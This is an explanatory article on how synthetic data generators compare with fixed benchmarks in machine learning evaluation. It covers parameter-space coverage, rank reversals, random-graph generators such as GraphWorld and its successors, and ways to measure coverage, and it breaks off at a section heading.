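# Synthetic data generators and fixed benchmarks: how coverage of the parameter space changes what an evaluation can show

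## Fixed benchmarks, generators and the space of possible test datasets

Machine learning researchers compare methods by scoring them on test data. The data usually come from a fixed benchmark, a set of datasets or questions that stays the same for every method tested. For example, teams might score every new image classifier on the same 10,000 labeled photographs. The main alternative is a generator, a program that produces random test datasets from chosen settings. An evaluator who wants a harder dataset, or fifty more of the same kind, can change a setting and run the program again.

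A score on a fixed benchmark describes performance on those datasets and gives little information about datasets unlike them. A generator lets the evaluator track how performance changes across a range of conditions, but only conditions written into the program. The distinction is a little blurred in practice, because a researcher can run a generator once and publish the output as a fixed benchmark. Other people can then draw new datasets at other settings only if the researcher also publishes the program.

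### Terms

Suppose a hospital wants software that fills in missing entries in tables of patient records, and an evaluator writes a generator to test the candidates. A parameter is a setting that the evaluator gives the generator before it runs. The evaluator might ask for 100 patients with ten readings each and a 10 percent chance that any reading goes missing. The generator writes a complete table and then deletes readings at random. A property is a quantity measured on the finished dataset, such as the share of readings actually missing, which might be 9.3 percent. Parameters influence properties but do not always determine them. A real table from the hospital has no parameters, since nobody chose its share of missing readings in advance. It does have properties, so those are what real and generated data must be compared on.

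The generator can keep a copy of every reading it deletes. These copies are the ground truth, or correct answers, against which the evaluator can check each value that the software fills in. In the hospital's own tables, nobody knows what the blanks would have contained. *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* (2018) calls this a common difficulty with experimental data. When the correct answers are unknown, researchers compare methods with one another or with an accepted standard, such as cell types that experts have sorted by hand.

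A property space has one coordinate for each measured property of a dataset. With two properties, such as the number of patients and the share of missing readings, each table is a point on a plane. *Instance spaces for machine learning classification* (Muñoz, Villanova and colleagues, 2017) treats classification datasets this way, and *GraphWorld* (Palowitch, Mayer and colleagues, 2022) describes each curated graph dataset as just one point in the space of all possible datasets for its task. Where a dataset falls depends on which properties the evaluator measures, so two very different datasets can share a point if they differ only in properties that weren't measured.

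Coverage is how much of a stated space of parameters or properties a set of test datasets reaches. If the hospital's tables can be missing 0 to 60 percent of their readings, a test set whose tables are all missing between 5 and 10 percent covers a twelfth of that range. The target distribution is the mix of cases on which the evaluator wants to know performance. For example, nine tables in ten might come from ordinary wards and have few gaps, while one in ten comes from the emergency department and is missing half its readings. Representativeness is how closely the frequencies in a test set match those of a stated target population, so a representative test set here would keep the nine-to-one ratio.

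Coverage and representativeness can conflict. A test set with equal numbers of tables at every level from 0 to 60 percent covers the range well but represents the hospital poorly. It is better than a representative set for finding where the software breaks down, but worse for estimating how often the staff will meet a wrong value. Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking in Optimization*, list diversity and representativeness as separate requirements for a good set of test problems. They also want problems with known best solutions and characteristics the evaluator can tune.

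### Two methods and three datasets

An invented example shows what coverage can change. Let z measure how noisy a dataset is, from 0 for the cleanest data anyone expects to encounter to 1 for the noisiest. Method A scores 0.9 − 0.4z, so its score falls from 0.9 on the cleanest data to 0.5 on the noisiest. Method B scores 0.7 at every noise level.

Suppose a fixed benchmark has three datasets, at z = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Method A scores higher than method B on all three, with an average of 0.82 against 0.70. Anyone reading those results would choose A.

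| Noise z | Method A | Method B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.70 | +0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.70 | +0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.70 | +0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.70 | −0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 |

Averaged over the whole range, with every value of z weighted equally, A scores 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, the same as B. Above z = 0.5, B is better. A change in which of two methods does better as test conditions change is called a rank reversal, and the three-dataset average does not show it.

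The average over the whole range is not much better as a guide, because it makes the choice between A and B look unimportant when it matters to almost every user. A is the better choice for a user whose data sit near z = 0.2, and B for one whose data sit near 0.8. Each user needs both curves and some idea of their own target distribution. Because A's curve is a straight line, its average under any target distribution is 0.9 minus 0.4 times the average noise, so A wins whenever the average noise is below 0.5. For a curve that bends, the spread of the noise would matter as well as its average.

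David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorems for optimization are an extreme version of the same tie. If every conceivable problem counts equally, no search method beats any other on average. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues discuss critics of the theorems' practical importance, who point out that the problems people want to solve have compact descriptions and so are far from arbitrary. Either way, anyone who ranks methods needs to state which problems count and how much.

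More datasets would not necessarily have exposed the reversal. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) notes that comparison studies often include at most 10 to 15 datasets, which is probably too few given how widely performance varies between datasets. But even three hundred datasets between z = 0.1 and z = 0.3 would only measure A's lead in that region more precisely.

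An evaluator who had recorded z for the three datasets might notice that A's scores lie on a line and extend it to the crossing at 0.5. That extension would be a guess, because the three results would be the same if A's score stopped falling at 0.75, and then B would never catch up. Only test data at higher noise can distinguish the two possibilities, and the evaluator can make such data with a generator.

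In *Testing Heuristics* (1995), the operations researcher John Hooker argued that competitive testing shows which algorithm is faster but not why, and he called for controlled experiments like those in other empirical sciences. Here, the curves suggest that noise caused A's steady decline with z, provided that nothing else changed along with it. If the noisier datasets were also smaller, the evaluator could not tell whether noise or size had hurt A. *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018), a white paper on methods that sort data into groups, therefore advises researchers to vary the characteristics of simulated data as independently as possible.

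### The simplest random graph

In the two-method example, the evaluator could place a dataset at any z. Real generators offer less direct control, and the simplest graph generator shows why. A graph is a set of nodes and edges, each edge linking two nodes. In a graph of friendships among Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan, the people are nodes and the friendships are edges. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo are all friends with one another, and Dan is friends only with Cleo. A node's degree is its number of edges, so Cleo has degree 3 and Dan has degree 1. Three nodes that all link to one another, like Ada, Ben and Cleo, form a triangle. Density is the number of edges divided by the number of possible edges. Four nodes make six pairs, and this graph has four edges, so its density is 4/6, or about 0.67.

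Whether a quantity is a parameter or a property can depend on the generator. The Erdős–Rényi random graph usually has two parameters, the number of nodes n and a probability p. The generator links each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of nodes with probability p, independently of the others, so the number of edges is a property that varies by chance. Barabási (2014), in *Network Science*, shows three graphs generated with 12 nodes and p = 1/6, which have 10, 10 and 8 edges. Erdős and Rényi themselves used a different version that places a chosen number of edges at random, which makes the edge count a parameter.

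A graph with 9 nodes has 36 possible edges. At p = 1/2, the number of edges is distributed like the number of heads in 36 tosses of a fair coin, with a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of √(36 × 1/2 × 1/2) = 3. About 97 graphs in 100 have between 12 and 24 edges, a density between one third and two thirds. Only about one graph in 840 has fewer than 9 edges or more than 27. The graph with no edges turns up on average once in 2³⁶ runs, or roughly 69 billion.

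This happens even though p = 1/2 makes all 2³⁶ possible labeled graphs equally likely. About 9 billion of them have exactly 18 edges and only one has none, so drawing graphs uniformly produces densities near 1/2 far more often than densities near 0 or 1.

The remedy is to draw p itself at random, evenly between 0 and 1, before making each graph. The chance of getting exactly k edges is then the average, over all values of p, of the chance at each value:

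∫₀¹ C(36, k) pᵏ (1 − p)³⁶⁻ᵏ dp = 1/37,

where C(36, k) is the number of ways to choose k edges from 36. The answer does not depend on k. Every edge count from 0 to 36 is equally likely, and nearly half of all graphs now have fewer than 9 edges or more than 27. The program that makes each graph has not changed at all, only the way the evaluator picks its setting.

In *Same Stats, Different Graphs*, Chen, Soni and colleagues (2019) tested both strategies by measuring ten properties on all 274,668 structurally different graphs with 9 nodes and comparing this full list with samples from five generators. Fixing p at 1/2 matched the frequencies in the full list best but covered the range of properties poorly. Drawing p at random was among the best for coverage but matched the frequencies less closely.

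The target population in that comparison was every possible graph of a given size, which is rarely what a practitioner cares about. Real networks tend to have low density, so a representative sample of all possible 9-node graphs would differ from most collections of real networks.

Spreading test graphs across the range of one property also doesn't spread them across the range of others. If the 9 nodes are split into a group of four and a group of five, and each node is linked to every node in the other group and none in its own, the graph has 20 edges and no triangles. An Erdős–Rényi generator with p = 20/36 produces graphs with the same average density, but they contain about 14 triangles on average and almost never have none. An evaluator who looked only at density would wrongly believe the test set covered graphs like the first one. Adding triangle counts would expose the gap, but even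 a longer list of properties can miss large differences. Chen and colleagues show four graphs with 12 nodes, 21 edges and 10 triangles each, only three of which are connected.

### An older complaint about standard repositories

A collection of real datasets also has a distribution over property space, although usually nobody chose it. For many years, the standard collection for research on classification (sorting cases into categories) was the repository at the University of California, Irvine, or UCI. It held over 100 datasets by 1997, when the computer scientist Steven Salzberg published a critique of how researchers were using it.

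In *On Comparing Classifiers*, Salzberg (1997) called the UCI repository "a very limited sample of problems", many of them easy. He credited the point to Robert Holte, who had shown in 1993 that very simple rules do well on most of the commonly used datasets. Salzberg argued that unless the UCI datasets represent some larger population of problems, a comparison on them supports conclusions only about those datasets.

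He also worried that datasets were over-used. Holte had found as many as 75 different published accuracy figures for a single dataset. Salzberg asked readers to imagine 100 researchers who each compare the same two equally good methods. About five of them will find a difference that passes the usual 5 percent significance test, and only those five will publish. In drug testing, repeating the trial with new patients would catch the mistake, but repeating an experiment on a static dataset means running the same programs on the same data, which gives the same answer.

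Muñoz and colleagues took up the complaint two decades later. They credited UCI with making results comparable across studies, but worried that developers who know its datasets well will build algorithms that suit those datasets. If less familiar kinds of data are common in medical diagnosis, for example, choosing the wrong algorithm could do serious harm. This is an argument about what could happen, and measurements are needed to determine the size of the effect.

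Generators address only some of these objections. They supply fresh data on demand, which Salzberg's repeat experiment needs, and Salzberg recommended artificial data for testing an algorithm's strengths and weaknesses more precisely. But they widen the range of cases tested only if the evaluator chooses settings beyond the familiar ones. They also give researchers a new way to make their own methods look better. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) warns that the inventors of a method may design the simulation that tests it, and can pick data and performance measures that suit it. For example, the inventor of method A could generate a thousand datasets, all with z below 0.5. The paper proposes a shared set of synthetic benchmarks that grows over time, instead of a new simulation for every new method.

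### What real datasets offer

The reliance on shared real data that Salzberg criticized had been an improvement on earlier practice. He cites a 1996 survey by Lutz Prechelt of nearly 200 papers on neural network learning algorithms, in which 29 percent of the new algorithms had not been tested on any real problem. A public repository lets researchers check each other's published results and quickly test whether a new idea is plausible.

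Real data also contain structure that the designers of a generator did not think to include. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with the same average degree as the Internet's router network, the best-connected router would have a degree of about 20. Barabási reports degrees close to 1,000 in the real network. A researcher who had worked only with the random graph would have had no reason to test a method on such hubs.

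*Fundamental Experimental Research in Machine Learning* gives a theoretical reason for also testing on real data. A learning method searches a restricted set of possible rules. It works in practice only if that set is small enough to search and contains a good approximation to the unknown rule behind the data. Whether this holds for the problems people actually face depends on those problems, so researchers find out by testing on many real datasets. The author of a generator chooses the rule behind its data, so success on generated data shows that the method can learn that sort of rule, but not how often such rules occur in the world.

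For these reasons *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* recommends collections that combine simulated and real data. *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking* adds that researchers should measure the same summaries on simulated and real datasets and show that the relevant ones agree. The hospital would then need to check how many readings are missing from its own tables, and which ones tend to be missing together, before setting the generator's parameters. Deleting readings independently at random, as the program above does, would probably fail this check, because a patient who misses one blood test has often missed the others taken from the same sample.

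## GraphWorld: a million generated datasets for testing graph neural networks

In 2022, researchers were judging most new graph neural networks on about five datasets. Palowitch and colleagues at Google argued that researchers could learn little from five datasets about performance on the varied graphs that companies work with. They built GraphWorld, a system that generates test datasets and runs a list of models on each one. Researchers have since extended or replaced its generator several times, most recently in September 2026.

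### Graph neural networks and node classification

A graph neural network is a machine learning model whose input is a graph with a list of numbers, or features, for each node. In Cora, one of the standard test datasets, the nodes are research papers and the edges are citations. In the usual task, node classification, the model trains on some papers with known research fields and then predicts the fields of the others.

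Most graph neural networks work by message passing. In each layer, every node collects its neighbors' numbers, combines them with its own and applies a function learned in training. After two layers, a node's numbers also depend on its neighbors' neighbors. The networks differ mainly in how they combine the numbers. The graph convolutional network (GCN) averages them, the graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds them up, and the graph attention network (GAT) learns to give some neighbors more weight than others.

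Whether averaging helps depends on the neighbors' classes. Suppose each node has one feature, equal to +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a first-class node has four neighbors. If all four are also in the first class, the average over the five nodes is still 1 before noise, but the noise shrinks to 1/√5, or about 0.45, so the node's class is much easier to guess. If two of the four are in the second class, the average drops to 0.2 with the same noise, and the model would do better with the node's own feature alone. If all four are in the second class, the average is −0.6, which is useful again because the network can learn that a negative average goes with the first class.

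Edge homogeneity, which many later authors call homophily, is the share of a graph's edges that link nodes of the same class. In the example, averaging helps most when homogeneity is 1, hurts at 0.5 and helps again at 0.

### How GraphWorld makes and uses a dataset

A GraphWorld user supplies a list of models, a range for each generator parameter, a scoring rule and the number of datasets to make. For each dataset, the system goes through four steps:

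1. It draws the parameters at random from their ranges.
2. It draws one dataset at those settings.
3. It trains and tests every model on that dataset.
4. It logs the scores together with the parameters and the measured properties of the graph.

No dataset depends on any other, so the work can be split among many machines. Palowitch's team used up to 1,000 at a time.

For node classification, the generator is a stochastic block model, a random graph with built-in groups. The program assigns each node to a cluster, which is also the node's class, so the true labels are known. It links each pair of nodes with probability p if they share a cluster and q if they don't. When p = q, this is the Erdős–Rényi graph, and the edges carry no information about class. GraphWorld uses a version in which some nodes have a higher expected degree than others.

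The ratio p/q and the number of clusters together fix the expected edge homogeneity. With k large clusters of equal size, a node has k − 1 times as many potential neighbors outside its cluster as inside it. The expected homogeneity is therefore

p / (p + (k − 1)q).

With five clusters, this is 0.2 when p = q and about 0.71 when p is ten times q, the highest ratio in GraphWorld's range.

The program makes the features by drawing a random center for each cluster and scattering the cluster's nodes around it with a standard deviation of 1. One parameter controls how far apart the centers tend to be. When it is zero, the centers coincide and the features are useless for telling the classes apart.

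Each model trains on five labeled nodes per class and uses another five per class to choose between settings. In a graph with 343 nodes and five classes, this leaves 293 nodes for testing. The score is the area under the ROC curve, scaled so that 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. A score of 70 for one class means that the model ranks a random node in the class above a random node outside it 70 percent of the time. GraphWorld averages the class scores.

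Palowitch's team also generated datasets for two other tasks. In link prediction, a graph neural network trains on 80 percent of the edges in a block-model graph and must distinguish the hidden edges from randomly chosen pairs of nodes. In the other task, the network takes many Erdős–Rényi graphs of 5 to 30 nodes and estimates how often a triangle with an extra edge attached occurs in each.

Ten of the 11 graph neural networks, each using its best overall settings, counted the pattern about as poorly as always guessing the average count. Their errors were between 0.97 and 1.02, on a scale where that guess scores 1. GIN scored 0.21, and a simple linear regression that used only the graph's density scored 0.52. The set-up probably explains much of this. Every node had the same feature, the number 1, so averaging the features of a node's neighbors always gives 1. A network that does this learns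 almost nothing about the graph, while GIN sums the features and can learn at least each node's degree.

### A million datasets for under $120

GraphWorld also compared the 11 networks with simpler baselines. For node classification, these were a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is an ordinary neural network that uses only the features, and personalized PageRank, which uses only the edges. Personalized PageRank follows random paths from the labeled nodes and gives every other node the class whose paths reach it most often.

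A network's performance depends on its hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher picks before training, such as the number of layers. Palowitch and colleagues ran each task in three tuning modes:

- **Random mode:** every model gets randomly chosen hyperparameters on each dataset. For node classification, this mode used 1,000,000 datasets.
- **Shared mode:** each model uses the one combination that had the best average score in random mode. This mode used 700,000 datasets.
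- **Tuned mode:** each model tries 100 combinations on every dataset and keeps the one that does best on the nodes set aside for tuning. This mode used only 7,000 datasets.

The random mode took 1,047 processor-hours, or less than four seconds per dataset for all 13 models. The team put its node classification experiments at under $120 and 10 hours of running time, without graphics processors. They compared this with an experiment on three models and one large real dataset, which took over 40 hours on four graphics processors and would cost more than $500.

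GraphWorld needs little compute because its graphs had at most 512 nodes and its networks had at most 16 channels per layer. The team found that the number of nodes had a negligible effect on scores and suggested that small graphs may often be enough for testing new designs. But the graphs ranged only from 128 to 512 nodes, so this finding gives little evidence about graphs with millions.

### Rankings outside the usual region

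The main finding is that the rankings of models depend on the graphs' average degree and edge homogeneity. Palowitch's team plotted the generated graphs and the standard real datasets by these two properties, and the real datasets covered only a small region of the plot. Rankings changed little within that region but shifted outside it, most sharply around a homogeneity of 0.5 and at low average degrees. The team concluded that the standard datasets cannot produce rankings that generalize, and that researchers risk designing networks to suit those datasets.

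The plots show three models: GCN; APPNP, which spreads information through the graph with a form of PageRank; and FiLM, which uses a node's own features to adjust the messages it receives. The height at each point is the model's mean reciprocal rank among all 13 models, where first place counts as 1, second as 1/2, third as 1/3 and so on. Dropping from first to second therefore lowers a model's reciprocal rank by 0.5, while dropping from 12th to 13th lowers it by less than 0.01.

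This measure can make small differences look large. The plots use data from the shared mode, in which seven of the 13 models had average scores within 0.25 points of one another. A model could fall from first place to seventh on some graphs while losing very little accuracy. Someone choosing a model for such graphs would need the scores as well as the ranks.

The location of the sharp shifts is also somewhat suspect because of how the team picked its datasets. Only the random mode drew all the parameters at once, while the other two modes varied one parameter at a time and held the rest at a default.

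| Parameter | Range | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes | 128 to 512 | 343 |
| Ratio p/q | 1 to 10 | 3.98 |
| Average degree | 1 to 20 | 1.75 |
| Variance of the feature centers | 0 to 5 | 0.20 |
| Number of clusters | 2 to 6 | 5 |

Two more parameters control how unequal the cluster sizes and the degrees are.

The team chose the default parameter values because scores vary most around them. They divided each parameter's range into bins, measured how strongly the scores in each bin responded to the other parameters, and set the default to the combination of values with the strongest responses. With this default, a few datasets can reveal differences between models, but the test set is deliberately unrepresentative.

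With five clusters of nearly equal size and p/q = 3.98, the formula above gives a homogeneity of 3.98/7.98, or 0.50. The default average degree of 1.75 is also close to the bottom of its range, so the default sits where the plots show rankings changing most. If the system varied one parameter at a time, most of its graphs must lie near two lines on the plane, at a homogeneity of about 0.5 and an average degree of about 1.75, with few graphs elsewhere. The shifts may still be real, and the two-class example gives a reason to expect trouble near 0.5. A plot of the million datasets from the random mode would test this better, because those datasets spread over the whole plane.

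### Why the best model changes with the tuning mode

A different node classifier came first in each mode.

| Model | Random mode | Shared mode | Tuned mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 66.1 | 71.5 | 72.0 |
| APPNP | 62.3 | 74.2 | 79.2 |
| GCN | 63.5 | 71.3 | 81.5 |
| MLP (features only) | 64.1 | 71.5 | 70.9 |
| PageRank (edges only) | 59.6 | 52.3 | 59.6 |

GCN ranked seventh in the random mode and first in the tuned mode, although its lead over SuperGAT, an attention network, was only 0.2 points, less than the margin of error on either score. FiLM fell from first to tenth. The simplest interpretation is that GCN, unlike FiLM, needs careful tuning.

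But the datasets changed along with the tuning. According to the team, PageRank has no hyperparameters to tune, yet its score fell by seven points between the random and shared modes. The likely cause is the low default degree. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with an average degree of 1.75, about 17 percent of nodes have no edges, and a method that uses only edges has to guess their class.

PageRank's return to 59.6 in the tuned mode is harder to explain, since the shared and tuned modes supposedly drew their datasets in the same way. Perhaps they didn't, or perhaps the team did tune PageRank, because their hyperparameter list includes three possible values for one PageRank setting. Either way, the table doesn't let us tell how much of GCN's ten-point gain between those modes came from tuning. The team could have found out by running all three modes on the same datasets.

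Link prediction had a more consistent winner. GIN came first in all three modes, though in the tuned mode it led second-place ARMA by only 0.02 points.

Varying one parameter at a time also hides interactions between parameters. In the two-class example, increasing a node's neighbors from four to eight raises the ratio of signal to noise from 2.2 to 3 if they all share its class, but lowers it from 0.45 to 0.33 if only half do. An evaluator who varied only the number of neighbors would report that extra edges help if the default homogeneity was 1, but that they hurt if it was 0.5.

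Defaults differ a lot between studies. Before GraphWorld, Tsitsulin, Palowitch and colleagues varied the parameters of a similar block model one at a time in *Synthetic Graph Generation to Benchmark Graph Learning* (2021). Their default average degree was 20, compared with 1.75 in GraphWorld. In their classification experiments, half of each node's edges led out of its cluster by default, and the quality of the features mattered more than the density of edges within clusters. That result might have been different if the default had made the edges more informative.

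Even the random mode excluded graphs in which two nodes are more likely to be connected if they belong to different classes, because GraphWorld requires p ≥ q. With at most six clusters, the expected homogeneity cannot go below 1/6. A network of buyers and sellers, in which nearly every edge joins a buyer to a seller, has a homogeneity near 0, so GraphWorld's block model cannot produce one, however many datasets it generates.

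### Changing the generator

All of GraphWorld's node classification results came from one family of random graphs. *Examining the Effects of Degree Distribution and Homophily in Graph Learning Models* (Yasir, Palowitch and colleagues, 2023) added two more families to the system, mainly out of concern about degree, the number of edges a node has. In many real networks, the paper notes, the number of nodes with degree d falls off as a power of d, so a few hubs have a huge number of edges. GraphWorld's block model only approximates this pattern.

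One of the new generators, CABAM, adds nodes one at a time. Each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many edges, which produces hubs, and a separate parameter sets how often it links within its own class. The degrees follow a power law whose exponent is always 3. The other generator, LFR, comes from research on finding communities in networks. Users can set separate exponents for the degrees and the community sizes, as well as the mix of edges within and between communities.

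Yasir's team generated 100,000 graphs with each of the three generators and tested the same 11 networks on them. Each graph had between about 1,000 and 4,100 nodes. The new generators produced degree distributions that the block model did not, and a wider range of homogeneity, especially at the low end.

GCN, GIN, SGC and the three attention networks (GAT, GATv2 and SuperGAT) were sensitive to the generator, meaning their scores differed between the three kinds of graph. FiLM, APPNP, GraphSAGE, ARMA and the Transformer were not. These insensitive networks seemed to rely more on node features. They did much better than the others at low homogeneity, but their scores fell more when the features were weak.

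It is less clear what the sensitive networks were reacting to. Yasir and colleagues plotted scores against homogeneity, the degree exponent and feature strength, one at a time, and grouped the networks by how similar their curves looked. Two graphs with the same homogeneity but different generators can still differ in average degree, cluster sizes and hubs. Any of these differences could separate the curves, so networks that seem sensitive to the generator may be sensitive to a property that the plot did not hold constant.

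In GraphWorld and its extension, features depend on a node's class and not directly on its position in the graph. Aliakbarisani, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperbolic Benchmarking Unveils Network Topology-Feature Relationship in GNN Performance*, linked the two. Their generator, HypNF, places every node at a random point on a circle and gives it a target degree. Two nodes link with probability

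1 / (1 + χ^β),

where χ is the distance between them along the circle, divided by the product of their target degrees and a scaling constant. Nearby nodes are therefore likely to link, and popular nodes can link over longer distances. The exponent β controls how strict the rule is. At χ = 2, for example, the probability is 32 percent when β = 1.1 but only 11 percent when β = 3.

A high β also creates triangles, because two nodes that are both close to a third are usually close to each other. A block model gives its user only indirect control over triangles. Each feature also has a point on the circle, and a node is likely to have the features near it. The program then scatters a center for each class around the circle and tends to give nodes the class of a nearby center. The name HypNF refers to hyperbolic geometry, because the circle and the target degrees together are equivalent to positions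 in a hyperbolic plane.

Aliakbarisani's team tested every combination of settings, so their data do show how the settings interact. Seven parameters with two values each gave 128 combinations, and ten random graphs for each combination made 1,280 datasets for link prediction. Four class counts and four levels of class clustering raised the total to 20,480 for node classification. Most notably, when nodes had an average of three features each, graph neural networks classified them better than models that used only features. When the average was 30, the difference nearly vanished, and the plain MLP nearly matched the most complicated network in the test. With only two values per parameter, the results don't show where between 3 and 30 the advantage disappears.

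In link prediction, the two models that use hyperbolic geometry performed best. Aliakbarisani and colleagues interpret this as evidence that such models capture essential properties of networks. But the generator also used hyperbolic geometry to build the graphs, so the models' assumption matched the data. These models might have no advantage on data from a different generator.

Like GraphWorld, HypNF does not generate graphs whose edges favor unlike nodes. When it assigns classes at random, the expected homogeneity is one divided by the number of classes, and every other setting in the HypNF paper raises it.

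### Unseen graphs and low homogeneity

The scores from 2022 to 2024 are mostly of historical interest because the comparison now includes newer networks. The generators have also changed what researchers can test.

*GraphUniverse* (Van Langendonck, Miolane and colleagues, 2025) made homogeneity a parameter that the user can set anywhere from 0 to 1. In GraphWorld's node classification, a model trains on some nodes of a graph and is tested on other nodes of the same graph. GraphUniverse instead generates a family of graphs that share a set of communities, each with its own typical features and degrees, so a model can train on some graphs and be tested on new ones.

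The ranking depended on which test the team used. GIN did very well on single graphs and poorly on unseen ones, while the newer neural sheaf diffusion did the reverse. GPS, which combines message passing with the attention mechanism of a transformer, was consistently at the top. On single graphs with a homogeneity of 0.05 to 0.25, H2GCN and ChebNet, two networks suited to such graphs, beat the others, but on unseen graphs they had no clear lead over standard networks.

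Van Langendonck and colleagues suggested that GIN may have succeeded on single graphs by memorizing their structure. The amount of data could also explain the result. Each single graph had 1,000 nodes, while each family had 1,000 graphs, so models tested on families had far more nodes to learn from. A network that learns well from little data could look worse in the family test even if it memorized nothing.

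The results partly support GraphWorld's advice to use small graphs. Networks trained on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes lost only about 2 percent when they classified nodes in graphs of up to 700. However, GIN counted triangles well in graphs of the size it was trained on but failed on larger ones.

The same team compared both kinds of generated data with real collections of graphs, mostly molecules. Among message-passing networks, rankings on GraphUniverse data correlated positively with rankings on every real collection, while rankings on GraphWorld-style data correlated negatively with those on about half. But the GraphWorld-style data was a single 1,000-node graph with average properties for each collection. GraphWorld is designed to vary those properties, so the comparison tested one graph more than it tested GraphWorld.

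A much larger comparison using GraphUniverse appeared in November 2026. Participants in an open competition implemented published networks and ran them through the organizers' common test, which covered 12 combinations of homogeneity, average degree and degree distribution. Bernárdez, Telyatnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Deep Learning Challenge 2026*, analyzed 65 entries. Of these, 34 were graph neural networks and 31 were topological networks, which also pass messages between groups of more than two nodes.

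The lowest homogeneity setting, 0 to 0.1, was below the range that GraphWorld's block model is designed to produce. At that setting, the graph neural networks identified communities slightly better than the topological networks, with an average accuracy of 30.9 percent against 30.6. At the highest setting, 0.9 to 1, the topological networks led by 59.7 percent to 57.7. This rank reversal is small, and the topological networks' lead at high homogeneity disappears in the medians, which were 61.7 percent for graph neural networks and 61.6 for topological ones.

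The task mattered more than the homogeneity. In counting triangles, the graph neural networks averaged 1.85 times the error of the topological networks. Several graph neural networks still beat the topological average, and all of these had extra information about the structure around each node. Bernárdez and colleagues therefore suggested studying what structural information a network receives instead of which family it belongs to. They also warned that they had picked each entry's best version by its test score, which inflates the results of entries with many versions, and that properties their generator varied separately may be correlated in real data.

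Researchers also disagree about which degree distributions a realistic generator needs. Yasir's team added power laws because they considered them a fundamental property of many real networks. Messias, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *SynCo*, cite later evidence that true power laws are rare, especially in social networks. Their generator lets the user choose a normal, uniform or power-law degree distribution for each community, and it can divide communities into smaller groups. The user also sets the number of edges inside each community and in the whole graph, so the generator can make graphs in which 90 percent of edges run between communities.

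SynCo tests node clustering, where a method must find communities without seeing any labels. Its first graph has nine communities of 200 nodes. In six more graphs, six of those communities become smaller and sparser, ending at 80 nodes each. The score measures agreement with the true communities and has a maximum of 1. DGCluster had the best score on both the first graph (0.91) and the last (0.69), although two other methods beat it on two of the graphs in between. From the first graph to the last, NS4GC dropped in rank from second to ninth of 11 methods, while EGC_VGAE rose from tenth to second, mainly because its score fell only from 0.73 to 0.66.

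Each stage used a single graph, so some of these changes may be due to chance. The share of edges between communities may also have risen as the communities shrank. The first graph had 5,500 edges, with 4,500 inside communities, while the last had only 2,460 inside. If Messias and colleagues kept the total at 5,500, the share between communities rose from 18 to 55 percent, and NS4GC may have done worse because of those extra edges rather than the smaller communities. A second series of graphs, with that share held constant, would separate the two explanations.

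## How coverage is measured

Researchers measure coverage in several ways, and a set of test datasets can cover all of a space by one measure and almost none of it by another. GraphWorld's shared and tuned modes, which varied one parameter at a time, are an example. Suppose GraphWorld had only two parameters, each rescaled from 0 to 1, with the default in the middle. The datasets would form a cross inside a square, with one line for each parameter.

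### Boxes, hulls and cells

The simplest check is the range of each parameter or property. A bounding box combines the ranges. It is the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains every dataset, and its volume is

(b₁ − a₁) × (b₂ − a₂) × … × (b_d − a_d),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the lowest and highest values of property i. The coverage score is this volume divided by the volume of the box around the whole space. The cross reaches all four sides of the square, so it scores 100 percent even though the corners are empty.

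The diameter is the greatest distance between any two datasets. It is 1 for the cross and √2 for the square, so the cross scores 71 percent. Just two datasets at opposite corners of the square would get a perfect score on both the diameter and the bounding box.

The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every dataset. On a plane, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. The hull of the cross is a diamond with half the area of the square. It leaves out the square's corners but includes the empty areas between the cross's arms. A ring of datasets with nothing in the middle has the same hull as a full disk.

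To find gaps in coverage, the evaluator can divide each parameter's range into bins and count the grid cells that contain at least one dataset. With two parameters and ten bins for each, datasets arranged in a cross fill one row and one column, or 19 of 100 cells. With a hundred bins for each, they fill 199 of 10,000, or about 2 percent, so the score means little unless the evaluator reports the bin width.

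GraphWorld's node classification generator actually had seven parameters, and the measures disagree much more in seven dimensions.

| Coverage of a cross | Two parameters | Seven parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | 100% | 100% |
| Diameter | 71% | 38% |
| Convex hull | 50% | 0.02% |
| Cells, ten bins each | 19% | 0.0006% |

The box correctly shows that the evaluator tried extreme values of every parameter, but only the cell count makes it clear that they tried almost no combinations of unusual values.

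### Too many cells

Counting cells gives the most detailed picture but needs an enormous number of datasets. Ten properties with ten bins each make 10¹⁰ cells, so even GraphWorld's million random-mode datasets could fill at most 0.01 percent of them. Random datasets also tend to land in cells that others have already filled. If N datasets fall independently into M equally likely cells, the expected share of filled cells is

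1 − (1 − 1/M)ᴺ.

If datasets fall into cells uniformly at random, generating as many datasets as there are cells fills about 63 percent of the cells. Filling 99 percent takes about 4.6 datasets per cell, or 46 billion datasets for ten properties with ten bins each. Using two bins per property reduces the grid to 1,024 cells, but each cell spans half the range of every property, so datasets in the same cell can still differ widely.

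Some cells in a coverage grid can never be filled. For example, no graph combines zero density with a high number of triangles. The same problem affects *MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026), which measures coverage for the traveling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Its grid has one bin per value for whole-number properties and ten bins for continuous ones. On problems with 50 cities, six ways of generating test cases filled between 3.43 and 33.45 percent of the cells. Without knowing how many cells can be filled, we can't tell how close 33.45 percent is to the maximum. Comparisons between methods are safer, because the ratio of their coverage doesn't depend on the number of impossible cells. The best generator filled about a third more cells than the best earlier method, which reached 25.12 percent.

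### Every graph with nine nodes

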